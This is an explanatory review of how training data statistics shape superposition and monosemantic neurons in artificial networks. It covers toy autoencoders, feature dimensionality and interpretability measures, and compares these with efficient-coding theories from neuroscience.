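# How training data statistics shape superposition and monosemanticity in neural networks

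## Features, superposition and how they are measured

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number called its activation, and a layer's activations form a vector with one dimension per neuron. To understand a trained network, people often start by asking what each neuron responds to. Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning each responds to one kind of thing, such as curves or dog snouts, while polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated things. Monosemantic neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

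The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can store more properties of its inputs than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap. Whether overlap is useful depends on the training data. A property that appears in one input in a thousand seldom interferes with another, so the two can overlap with little harm, while two properties that are each present half the time interfere often. Researchers understand this best in small artificial models, where they choose the data themselves, and direct evidence from large networks is more limited.

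### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "mentions a month" or "contains a vertical edge", but nobody has a fully satisfactory account of what counts as a property. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If any function of the input counted, "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat". Restricting features to properties that humans can interpret would exclude the unnamed chemical regularities that a network may use to predict protein structures. Elhage, Hume and colleagues settle loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they acknowledge that this definition is slightly circular.

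The working assumption is that a network stores each feature along a direction in activation space, its feature direction. Take a layer with $m$ neurons and $d$ features. Write $f_i$ for the value of feature $i$ on a given input (zero if the feature is absent) and $w_i$ for its direction. The layer's activation vector, or hidden vector, is then

$$h = Wf = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i\, w_i ,$$

where the columns of the matrix $W$ are the feature directions. A feature can be a complicated function of the input; only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use for words: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", comes out close to "queen".

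Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis, and it probably does not hold for everything. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites language models that arrange the days of the week and the months on circles in a plane, which a single direction per feature does not describe well. The hypothesis holds often enough to be useful, and most of the mathematics of superposition depends on it.

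### Interference, and what counts as superposition

A later layer can read feature $i$ back by projecting the hidden vector onto $w_i$:

$$\langle w_i, h\rangle = \lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j .$$

The first term is the signal. The sum is the interference, which is what other active features add to the readout because their directions overlap with $w_i$. If all the directions are orthogonal, the interference vanishes. But a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ orthogonal directions, so with more features than that, some overlap is unavoidable. According to Shi and colleagues, the squared overlaps between $d$ directions of length one, summed over all ordered pairs of distinct directions, come to at least $d(d-m)/m$. Five features in two dimensions therefore have a total squared overlap of at least 7.5.

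Two facts limit the interference between features. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so each overlap can be tiny in a wide layer. Each overlap in the sum also multiplies a feature value $f_j$, which is zero when feature $j$ is absent, so how often the overlap matters depends on how often that feature appears in the data.

Overlap alone is not superposition, because a network could also pile features on top of one another and simply lose them. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, therefore define the term by two conditions on a set of features. The interference condition requires each feature's direction to overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set. The recoverability condition requires a single decoder, a function from the hidden vector back to feature values,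 that reconstructs every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. They measure the reconstruction by

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \hat f_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[f_i]} \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon ,$$

where $\hat f_i$ is the decoder's estimate. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The familiar phrase "more features than dimensions" describes the typical case, in which the recoverable set is larger than $m$. The definition itself also covers smaller sets.

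Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible example, two features in a single dimension. Each feature has the value 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. Their directions are $+1$ and $-1$, so $h = f_1 - f_2$. The decoder uses a ReLU, the common activation function that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero: it estimates $f_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This is exactly right when neither feature is present and when just one is. It fails only when both are, because then $h=0$ and the input looks empty. That happens with probability $p^2$, which gives

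$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The score is only 0.57 at $p = 0.3$, but it rises to about 0.95 at $p = 0.05$ and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. Storing one feature perfectly and reporting the other as always absent gives a total expected squared error of $p$, compared with $2p^2$ for the shared dimension, so sharing is better only when the features are rare enough that $p$ is below one half. If the decoder for the single stored feature outputs the dropped feature's average instead of zero, its error falls to $p(1-p)$ and the break-even point moves to one third.

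The choice of decoder matters as much as the data here. The best linear decoder for the same code scores exactly 1/2, no matter how rare the features are. Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear when a linear decoder is good enough and non-linear when a non-linear decoder is needed. A linear probe, which is a linear predictor that researchers fit to activations to test for a property, can therefore do badly on a feature that the network stores well.

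### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity and superposition are different properties, although people often use the terms interchangeably. Neurons can be polysemantic without any superposition, because polysemanticity describes how neurons respond, while superposition describes the geometry of features. For example, a layer of two neurons might represent two features, each on its own neuron. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, one neuron's activation becomes $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the other's becomes $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so both neurons depend on both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back recovers them.

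Activation functions like the ReLU make such rotated codes less likely. They act on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions and makes features more likely to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. But random starting weights can put two features on one neuron even when there are enough neurons to give each feature its own, and training can leave them there. Counting polysemantic neurons therefore does not measure superposition, yet most of the tools researchers use on real networks examine neurons.

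### The toy autoencoder

Studying superposition directly requires knowing the true features, which nobody knows for a trained network. Elhage and colleagues therefore used a small toy autoencoder that compresses $d$ synthetic features into $m < d$ dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them. Each feature value $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$ and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. $S$ is the feature sparsity, and $p = 1 - S$ is the probability that a feature is active. Feature sparsity is a property of the data and differs from activation sparsity, which is how few of the network's neurons are active on a given input. Each feature also has an importance $I_i$, which represents how much getting that feature right would help in a real task. For example, floppy ears would have high importance for a classifier that distinguishes dog breeds.

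The network computes

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b),$$

and training minimises the squared reconstruction error, weighted by importance:

$$L = \sum_{x} \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2 .$$

The same matrix $W$ compresses and reconstructs the input, so each feature $i$ has an unambiguous direction, the column $W_i$. The bias $b$ supplies the average value of any feature the network leaves out, and a slightly negative bias on a stored feature cancels small amounts of interference.

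The ReLU makes the real difference. Without it the model is linear and behaves like principal component analysis, the standard method of keeping only the directions along which data vary most. It stores the $m$ most important features and drops the rest, however sparse the data are. Elhage and colleagues explain this with an approximate form of the linear model's loss:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\big(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2 .$$

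Storing a feature at full length removes its share of the first sum, but overlap with other features adds to the second. In a linear model, storing more than $m$ features never gives a lower total than storing $m$. A ReLU changes this trade-off because, when a single feature is active, it removes any negative interference on the others. Directions that point away from each other then add nothing to the loss.

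A network with two dimensions for five features of differing importance stores more of them as sparsity increases. When all features are always present, it gives the two most important ones a dimension each and ignores the other three. At $S = 0.8$ it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At $S = 0.9$ it stores all five in a pentagon. The switches between such arrangements can be abrupt, and the paper charts them in phase diagrams.

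The toy autoencoders are tiny networks trained on synthetic data, with independent features in the basic version, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. But researchers can use them to change a single property of the data and look at the resulting directions. Much of the strongest evidence on training data and superposition comes from these autoencoders or from later models based on them.

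### Feature dimensionality

Once the directions are known, one can ask how much of the available space each feature gets. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature $i$ as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length one and the sum includes $j = i$. The numerator says how strongly the network stores the feature. The denominator adds up how much all features, including this one, extend along its direction. The result is the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself.

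For directions of length one the arithmetic is short. A feature at right angles to all others has $D = 1/1 = 1$, a dedicated dimension. In an antipodal pair, two features on exactly opposite directions, each has an overlap of $-1$ with the other, so $D = 1/(1+1) = 1/2$. In a triangle, three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, each overlap is $-1/2$, and

$$D = \frac{1}{1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

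Three features with $2/3$ of a dimension each fill the plane's two dimensions exactly. Each of the five features in a pentagon has $2/5$ of a dimension, which also adds up to two. A feature that the network does not store has a dimensionality of 0. In general, the dimensionalities of all features add up to at most $m$. Shi and colleagues point out that other papers call this quantity "feature capacity".

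Rotating the whole code leaves the measure unchanged, so rotation alone cannot make a code look like superposition. However, the measure is purely geometric. The triangle reconstructs a single active feature perfectly, but if all three features are active with the same strength, their directions cancel and the hidden vector is zero, exactly as for an empty input. The dimensionality is 2/3 in both cases. How often this cancellation occurs depends on the data.

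### Instruments for real networks

In a trained image or language model, both $W$ and the feature values are unknown, so feature dimensionality cannot be computed. Researchers use less direct measures, each of which misses some things.

The oldest widely used measure, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), compares neurons with a catalogue of human concepts. Bau and colleagues assembled images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. In a convolutional image network, each unit produces a map of activations over the image. The method takes the regions where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5 per cent and measures how well they overlap with the regions labelled with a given concept. The score is the intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover.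 A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and the method summarises a layer by the number of different concepts that have at least one detector. The threshold is low, but Bau and colleagues found that changing it left the ranking of networks stable.

They also tested the rotation argument by applying a random rotation to the activations of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, here trained to recognise scenes. The number of unique detectors fell by 80 per cent. The rotation lost no information, because a following layer can undo it and give exactly the same outputs. So in this network, individual neurons are more interpretable than arbitrary directions. The detector count can also fall sharply without any change in how many features the layer holds or how much they overlap.

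Network Dissection misses any concept that is not in its catalogue. It keeps only the best-matching label for each unit, so it records a unit that detects both dogs and cars as a detector of a single concept. It also ignores all but the strongest activations. More fundamentally, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even for successful detectors, the regions where the unit activates only partly match the regions labelled with the concept, and that a match does not show that the unit plays the role of that concept in the network's computation. Showing that would require removing the unit and seeing what changes.

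Newer scores drop the catalogue and ask whether the images that excite a neuron resemble one another. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, collect the images that activate a neuron most (about 30 are enough), crop them to the relevant part, and turn each into a vector $v_i$ with a separate model such as CLIP, which places images of similar content close together. The neuron's clarity is the average cosine similarity between these $N$ vectors:

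$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(v_i, v_j).$$

The polysemanticity score is calculated by splitting the images into two clusters, adding up the vectors within each, and taking one minus the cosine similarity of the two sums. A neuron that fires for parrots scores near zero because both clusters contain parrots, while one that fires for cellphones and rulers scores higher because its clusters lie further apart. In user studies with more than 200 participants, the scores correlated with human judgements at above 0.74.

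Such scores can make a neuron seem less or more focused than it is. A neuron for one abstract concept may have varied top images and hence low clarity, although it has a single meaning. Top images can also look coherent even when they don't reflect a single meaning. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which random directions produced coherent-looking top examples about as often as trained neurons did. A further problem is that the strongest activations are only a small part of what a neuron does. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) addresses this by averaging similarity over a large set of images, each weighted by how strongly it activates the neuron. People agreed with that score on which of two neurons was more focused in 79 per cent of cases, but in only 56 per cent when the two scores were within 0.1 of each other. That is little better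 than chance, so small differences in such scores are unreliable.

The third instrument looks for better directions than the neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a wide autoencoder that researchers train on a network's activations to rewrite them as a sum of a few learned directions. In its simplest form it minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b), \quad \hat h = Dz + c .$$

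$z$ holds the activations of the SAE's units, the columns of $D$ are the learned directions, and $U$, $b$ and $c$ are also learned. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction $\hat h$. The second penalises the total activity of the units, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher picks, and so pushes most of them to zero on any given input. Researchers usually use many more units than there are neurons, hoping that each feature in superposition will get its own unit.

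SAE units are often much more focused than neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports that the best neurons in CLIP's image encoder scored 0.01 on its measure of focus. The best units of one common type of SAE scored between 0.57 and 0.73 with no more units than the layer has neurons, and 1.00 with 64 times as many. The result at equal width shows that some directions are more meaningful than the neuron axes, but this would also be true of a rotated code with no superposition.

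The number of units in an SAE does not show how many features a network has, because the researcher chooses that number and a trained SAE can split one feature over several units or merge several into one. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) instead estimates the number of features from the entropy of the activity across SAE units, which measures how evenly the activity is spread. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives an effective number of features, which is 100 if 100 units are equally active but only a little more than two if two of them share nearly all the activity equally. This is one of the few attempts to measure superposition in real networks, and any errors in the SAE carry over to the estimate.

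### Where the data come in

The interference sum shows where the training data can make a difference:

- How rare features are, and how heavy-tailed their values, determines how often and how strongly each $f_j$ disturbs its neighbours.
- Correlation determines which features are active together, and for some correlated features interference can even help the readout.
- Features in a real corpus differ enormously in frequency, so they do not compete for space on equal terms.
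- The number of training examples and their order affect which of the possible arrangements a network ends up with.
- Engineers also change the inputs on purpose, by adding noise, cropping and recolouring images, or blending examples, and this alters the statistics from which the network learns.

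## Efficient coding: how neuroscience ties a neural code to its inputs

Neuroscientists studied how a neural code depends on its inputs decades before anyone looked for features in a trained network. Their best-known answer is efficient coding, the hypothesis that sensory neurons use their limited resources in a way that suits the statistics of natural inputs. Like the theory of superposition, it assumes that some resource is scarce and predicts which code best fits the data. But the scarce resource differs between the two theories, so sparse data can favour selective neurons in one and polysemantic neurons in the other.

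### Redundancy

The hypothesis grew out of information theory, in which less probable messages carry more information. Redundancy is the fraction of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused. Images are highly redundant because neighbouring patches usually look alike, as they do on a white wall. In *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, Attneave (1954) argued that most of the information in a picture lies along contours, where brightness or colour changes abruptly. When Attneave asked people to approximate a closed outline with ten dots, they mostly placed the dots where the outline bends most. For a similar reason, people can recognise a face from a line drawing that leaves out its predictable interior.

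Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, turned this into a hypothesis about nerve cells. Sensory relays, the stations where one set of neurons passes signals to the next, recode messages so that redundancy falls and little information is lost. To make this precise, Barlow treated nerve fibres as noiseless and binary. In each short time interval a fibre either carries an impulse (a spike) or doesn't. With $F$ fibres, $R$ intervals per second and an average of $I$ impulses per second in each fibre, the capacity in bits per second is

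$$C = -FR\,\big[q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)\big], \qquad q = I/R .$$

The number of fibres and the number of impulses both limit how much information a nervous system can carry, and it can use fewer of one by using more of the other. A fibre that is active in half of the intervals carries 1 bit per interval, or 2 bits per impulse, whereas a fibre that is active in a tenth of them carries 0.47 bits per interval, but 4.7 bits per impulse. So if impulses use a lot of resources and neurons use few, it is better to have many neurons that seldom fire.

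Forty years later, Barlow (2001) concluded in *Redundancy reduction revisited* that the original hypothesis had overemphasized compression. The two human optic nerves contain about two million fibres, but V1, the first visual area of the cortex, has roughly a billion neurons. Capacity seems to grow from the optic nerves to V1 while the amount of information cannot, so redundancy must increase.

Barlow also came to think that compressed codes are bad for learning. An animal needs to estimate how often things happen, but in a compressed code usually no neuron is active for one thing alone, so any count based on shared neurons includes occurrences of other things. Ten binary neurons can give a thousand states distinct patterns, but in the simpler of two models that Barlow describes, counting those states reliably takes about a thousand neurons. The contamination of counts in overlapping codes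 is closely related to interference, and a reconstruction loss like the toy autoencoder's does not measure this problem.

Barlow kept the other half of the hypothesis, that the brain must discover the statistical structure of its inputs. It is easy to find which signals are more frequent, but much harder to detect which combinations of signals are more likely. Barlow suggests that good coding makes this hidden redundancy explicit rather than removing it.

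### Sparse coding of natural images

Predicting particular neurons from such ideas requires the statistics of natural images. Field (1987) showed that low spatial frequencies, which are slow changes of brightness across the picture, account for most of the variance in natural scenes. Field (1987, 1994) also showed that wavelet-like filters, each covering a small region at one orientation and scale, describe such scenes sparsely, meaning that on any one image most filters give outputs near zero and a few give large ones. The 1994 paper proposed high kurtosis of the outputs as the signature of a sparse code.

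These filters look like the simple cells of V1. A simple cell responds to an edge or bar at a particular position, orientation and scale, and the pattern that drives it is its receptive field. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether an algorithm would arrive at such filters if it only had to describe images accurately and sparsely. They modelled an image patch $I(x,y)$ as a weighted sum of patterns $\phi_i$, called basis functions:

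$$I(x,y) \approx \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

This has the same form as $h=\sum_i f_i w_i$, the equation for a network's hidden vector. The basis functions correspond to feature directions and the coefficients $a_i$ to feature values. The difference is that in sparse coding each coefficient is the activity of a unit of its own. The algorithm minimises

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right),$$

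where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second is a penalty on activity, $\lambda$ sets the balance between them and $\sigma$ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried $|x|$, $\log(1+x^2)$ and $-e^{-x^2}$ for $S(x)$, with similar results. All three favour concentrated activity over spread-out activity of the same total energy. With the logarithm and $\sigma = 1$, for example, a single coefficient of 1 costs 0.69, but two coefficients of 0.71 cost 0.81 together.

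Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the algorithm holds the basis functions fixed and finds the coefficients for the current patch by following

$$\dot a_i = b_i - \sum_j C_{ij}\,a_j - \frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\,S'\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

until they settle (constant factors are absorbed into $\lambda$). Here $b_i$ is the projection of the patch onto $\phi_i$, and $C_{ij}$ is the overlap between $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$. The projection contains interference from every other active function, just as a linear readout of a hidden vector does. The middle term subtracts that interference, so overlapping functions compete to account for the same part of the patch. The toy autoencoder has no such competition, because it reads all features out in a single pass.

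In the second step, the algorithm adjusts the basis functions:

$$\Delta\phi_i(x,y) = \eta\,\big\langle a_i\,[I(x,y)-\hat I(x,y)]\big\rangle ,$$

where $\hat I$ is the reconstruction, $\eta$ is the learning rate and the brackets stand for an average over patches. Each function moves towards whatever the reconstruction missed while that function was active. The algorithm also rescales the functions so that all coefficients have equal variance. Otherwise the functions could grow longer and the coefficients smaller, which would lower the penalty without making the code any sparser.

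Olshausen and Field trained 192 functions on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They first filtered the photographs so that low frequencies would not dominate the error. After about 400,000 patches the functions had settled, and most of them resembled short edges at different positions, orientations and scales. Their average ratio of length to width was 1.3, compared with about 2 for simple cells. The kurtosis of the coefficients was 20, compared with 7 for random functions, at a reconstruction error of 10 per cent of the image variance. The random functions had nothing to do with the data, so the penalty alone is enough to make coefficients look sparse.

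Two controls connect the result to the training data. When Olshausen and Field built artificial images from sparse pixels, sparse gratings or sparse overlapping edge-like patches, the algorithm recovered the components in each case. They also applied principal component analysis, which uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. Its components mostly stretch across the whole image patch, and they look the same when the phases of the images are scrambled, which destroys the edges but preserves the pairwise correlations. Olshausen and Field (1996) write in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* that many important forms of image structure require statistics beyond pairwise correlations.

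A follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997), focuses on codes with more basis functions than the input has effective dimensions. These functions have to overlap, as feature directions do in superposition. Sparse autoencoders derive from this method.

### Allotting neurons to common stimuli

Sparse coding does not directly determine how many neurons common and rare inputs should get. *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations* (Ganguli and Simoncelli, 2012) solves this problem for a single quantity $s$, such as the orientation of an edge, whose values occur in the environment with probability density $p(s)$. Each neuron $n$ in a population of $N$ fires at an average rate $h_n(s)$, called its tuning curve, which is typically a bump around a preferred value. The number of spikes follows a Poisson distribution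 around this average, and the whole population is limited to an average of $R$ spikes per second.

Fisher information measures how precisely the spikes determine $s$:

$$I_f(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{h_n'(s)^2}{h_n(s)} .$$

Steep tuning curves help because a small change in $s$ then changes the firing rate a lot. Poisson noise grows with the rate, so the rate appears in the denominator.

Finding the best $N$ curves directly is hard, so Ganguli and Simoncelli start with identical, evenly spaced curves and then stretch and rescale them. A density $d(s)$ says how closely the neurons are packed around each value, and a gain $g(s)$ says how strongly they fire. Where neurons are packed twice as densely, their curves are half as wide. The Fisher information is then roughly proportional to $d(s)^2 g(s)$. To maximise a lower bound on the information that the spikes carry about $s$, one solves

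$$\max_{d,\,g}\int p(s)\,\log\!\big(d(s)^2g(s)\big)\,ds \quad\text{with}\quad \int d(s)\,ds=N,\;\; \int p(s)\,g(s)\,ds=R .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $d(s)$ to zero makes $2p(s)/d(s)$ constant, and the limit on neurons fixes the constant. The result is

$$d(s) = N\,p(s), \qquad g(s)=R .$$

The density of neurons tuned to a stimulus value $s$ should be proportional to $p(s)$, the probability of that value, and all neurons should have the same maximum firing rate. Each neuron then covers about the same share of the stimuli the animal encounters. The smallest difference that the population can detect is inversely proportional to $p(s)$, so perception should be most precise around common values.

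The best density of neurons depends on the goal. It is proportional to $p(s)$ if the population should maximise information, and to $\sqrt{p(s)}$ if it should minimise the average squared discrimination threshold. Suppose 100 neurons cover two equally wide ranges of orientation, one containing 90 per cent of edges and the other 10 per cent, spread evenly within each. Maximising information gives the ranges 90 and 10 neurons, while minimising squared thresholds gives them 75 and 25. Ganguli and Simoncelli say preliminary physiological and perceptual data for several sensory attributes fit the first rule. *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (2016) again derives a density proportional to the stimulus distribution, and notes that greater accuracy for common stimuli means less accuracy for rare ones.

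The derivation also needs some strong assumptions. Fisher information has to be a good proxy for the true objective, which is doubtful with few neurons or very short response times. The tuning curves have to cover the range evenly, and the distribution of stimuli has to stay fixed. The Poisson assumption matters less, because Ganguli and Simoncelli get the same densities for some kinds of correlated noise. The most restrictive assumption is that the neurons encode a single quantity. The solution extends to several quantities if they are statistically independent, but they see no straightforward extension to dependent ones.

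### Local receptive fields without an efficiency penalty

All of these theories assume that the code is optimal for something, but that assumption may not be necessary. Image classifiers such as AlexNet learn localised first-layer filters, which respond to a small part of their input, even though training does not penalise the filters' activity. However, the localisation may come partly from the convolutional architecture, which already restricts each filter to a small window.

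Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, removed that restriction. They trained a network with 100 hidden neurons, each connected to every pixel, to tell apart two kinds of synthetic image of 28 by 28 pixels. Neighbouring pixels were correlated in both, but the correlations reached twice as far in one class as in the other. To make an image, they drew correlated Gaussian values $z_{ij}$ and passed them through a saturating function:

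$$x_{ij} = \frac{\operatorname{erf}(g z_{ij}/\sqrt 2)}{Z(g)},$$

where $Z(g)$ keeps the variance at 1. With a small gain $g$ the images are nearly Gaussian and look blurry. With a large one most pixels sit near one of two extreme values, with sharp edges between regions.

The network classified more than 98 per cent of the images correctly. About half of its neurons ended up with localised receptive fields, and the other half with wave-like patterns across the image. Ingrosso and Goldt measured this with the inverse participation ratio of each neuron's weights,

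$$\mathrm{IPR}(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\big(\sum_i w_i^2\big)^2},$$

which is 1 if a neuron uses a single pixel and $1/784$ if it weights all 784 pixels equally. They then repeated the training with Gaussian images that had the same covariance as the originals. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but no localised fields appeared. Since the pairwise correlations were identical in the two experiments, the difference must come from higher-order statistics.

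Ingrosso and Goldt analysed a single neuron with a simplified activation function to find out which input statistics make its weights localise. The neuron's weight updates depend on the covariance of the pixels and on their fourth-order cumulant, the part of the averages $\langle x_i x_j x_k x_l\rangle$ that the covariance does not determine. The cumulant is zero for Gaussian data. When the updates included both terms, the weights became more localised as the gain rose, but without the cumulant they did not localise at any gain.

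Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, derived how this happens during learning, and found that the sign matters. They assume that distant pixels are nearly independent, that shifting or negating an image leaves its probability unchanged, and that there are many pixels. Early in training, the weights $w$ of a single ReLU neuron then follow

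$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1 w}{\sqrt{\langle\Sigma_1 w,\,w\rangle}}\right) - (\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,w ,$$

where $\tau$ is the learning rate, $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, and $\varphi$ acts on each entry separately. The second term keeps the weights from growing without limit. The first decides their shape. Multiplying by $\Sigma_1$ replaces each weight with a local average, and for pixels with variance 1 and kurtosis $\kappa$,

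$$\varphi(a) \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\left(a - \frac{\kappa-3}{6}\,a^3\right).$$

If the excess kurtosis $\kappa-3$ is negative, the cubic term is positive, so regions where the weights are already large grow disproportionately fast, and a small random bump in the starting weights turns into a localised field. If the excess kurtosis is positive, large weights grow less than proportionately and the bump flattens into a wave. Pixels that take only the values $+1$ and $-1$ have an excess kurtosis of $-2$, the lowest possible, and so favour localisation most. The excess kurtosis of Ingrosso and Goldt's images ranges between $-2$ and 0, so their experiments could not show what happens when it is positive.

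Simulations support this prediction. Lufkin and colleagues trained single neurons from 30 random starting points on two families of data with adjustable kurtosis. For both families, the inverse participation ratio was close to 1 when excess kurtosis was clearly negative and close to zero when it was positive. For one type of two-valued data, the equation also predicted the exact position of the field in 26 of 28 runs. In networks with ten hidden neurons, the rule held well when the output weights were fixed. When those weights could also learn, some neurons failed to localise even on favourable data.

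So the excess kurtosis of individual pixels is the deciding statistic, provided that the assumptions hold. Lufkin and colleagues show that kurtosis is not enough without them. They prove that for elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal probability are ellipses, the neuron's weights become sine waves under mild conditions, even when the kurtosis is infinite.

Lufkin and colleagues measure the kurtosis of the raw inputs, whereas Olshausen and Field measured the kurtosis of their sparse coding coefficients. A sparse code should produce coefficients with high kurtosis, but high kurtosis in the inputs prevents localisation in Lufkin and colleagues' networks. Localisation also depends on the learning method. Independent component analysis, which searches for directions along which the data look least Gaussian, produced localised fields from inputs with an excess kurtosis of 7.66.

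The rival account therefore explains localisation in small networks trained on synthetic images, but it does not yet replace efficient coding as an explanation of V1. Lufkin and colleagues' fields have no preferred orientation, unlike those of simple cells. Noise may partly explain orientation selectivity, since Karklin and Simoncelli link the two, and Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, finds that noise during training makes networks use sparse codes. A neuron with a localised field is not necessarily monosemantic, because many unrelated objects can appear in the same small part of an image.

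### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists say a neuron has mixed selectivity if its activity depends on more than one variable of a task, such as which object an animal saw and what the animal has to do with it. The selectivity is linear if the effects of the variables add together, and non-linear if the effect of one variable depends on the value of another.

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, argued that non-linear mixing is useful. They analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. After removing single neurons' selectivity for one aspect of the task, they could still decode that aspect from the population. They also estimated that the activity occupied many dimensions when the monkeys answered correctly and far fewer when they made errors.

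A small example shows why the extra dimensions help. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, and a later neuron should fire when exactly one of them is 1. It can't do this by applying a threshold to a weighted sum of $x$ and $y$. But if a third neuron computes $xy$, the later neuron can use $x+y-2xy$, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Adding neurons for linear mixtures such as $x+y$ would not help, because a weighted sum that includes them is still a weighted sum of $x$ and $y$.

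Polysemantic neurons look similar to these prefrontal neurons in a recording, but the usual explanation for polysemanticity is nearly the opposite. Superposition fits many rare features into few dimensions. In the prefrontal recordings, by contrast, there are a few task variables, each with a value on every trial, and the population uses many neurons to represent their combinations. A neuron that represents $xy$ could count as monosemantic if we treat the combination as a feature. Linear mixing is closer to a rotated code without superposition.

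### How far the analogy with superposition goes

The theories differ in what is scarce, in how many units the code has, and in what causes errors:

| Theory | What is scarce | Size of the code | Source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy reduction (1961) | Nerve fibres and impulses | Less capacity than the input channel | None; the fibres are noiseless |
| Sparse coding | Activity | Often as many units as input dimensions, or more | Whatever the reconstruction leaves out |
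| Allotting neurons to stimuli | Neurons and spikes | Many neurons for one quantity | Random spiking |
| Toy autoencoder | Dimensions | Fewer dimensions than features | Interference and dropped features |

The analogy is strongest in the role of the data. Principal component analysis does not capture the edges in natural images, and a toy autoencoder without a ReLU does not use the sparsity of its features. Both methods use only variances and pairwise correlations, so they miss the property of the data that makes a better code possible. Both theories also rely on only a few components being active at once.

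Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, combine the two theories on this basis. They treat a network's activations as a compressed mixture of many sparse features, to be recovered by sparse coding. As evidence that the mixture is linear, they show that a vision network's activations for separate images of an elephant and a pink ball add up to roughly its activations for an image of both, and they found the same pattern in ten further examples. The test supports additivity, but it does not show that the features overlap, because features on orthogonal directions would add up in the same way.

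The analogy fails for single neurons because sparse coding penalises activity and the toy autoencoder does not. The penalty favours units that each respond to one recurring pattern and otherwise stay silent. Without it, the autoencoder can spread a feature over all its neurons, and it packs more features into the same space as they become rarer. Sparser data can therefore make units more selective in a sparse code but more polysemantic in a compressed one. Even if a brain and an artificial network learn from the same images, they may represent them differently, because the brain has to save energy and the network has to save width.

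A neural system can also compress its input and then expand it. In the visual system, the optic nerve most resembles the bottleneck of a toy autoencoder, and V1, which has hundreds of times as many neurons as the nerve has fibres, is more like the wide layer of a sparse autoencoder. However, the eye may compress less than the cell counts suggest. Barlow points out that photoreceptors are much slower than optic nerve fibres and that only a small proportion of photoreceptors are in their working range in bright light.

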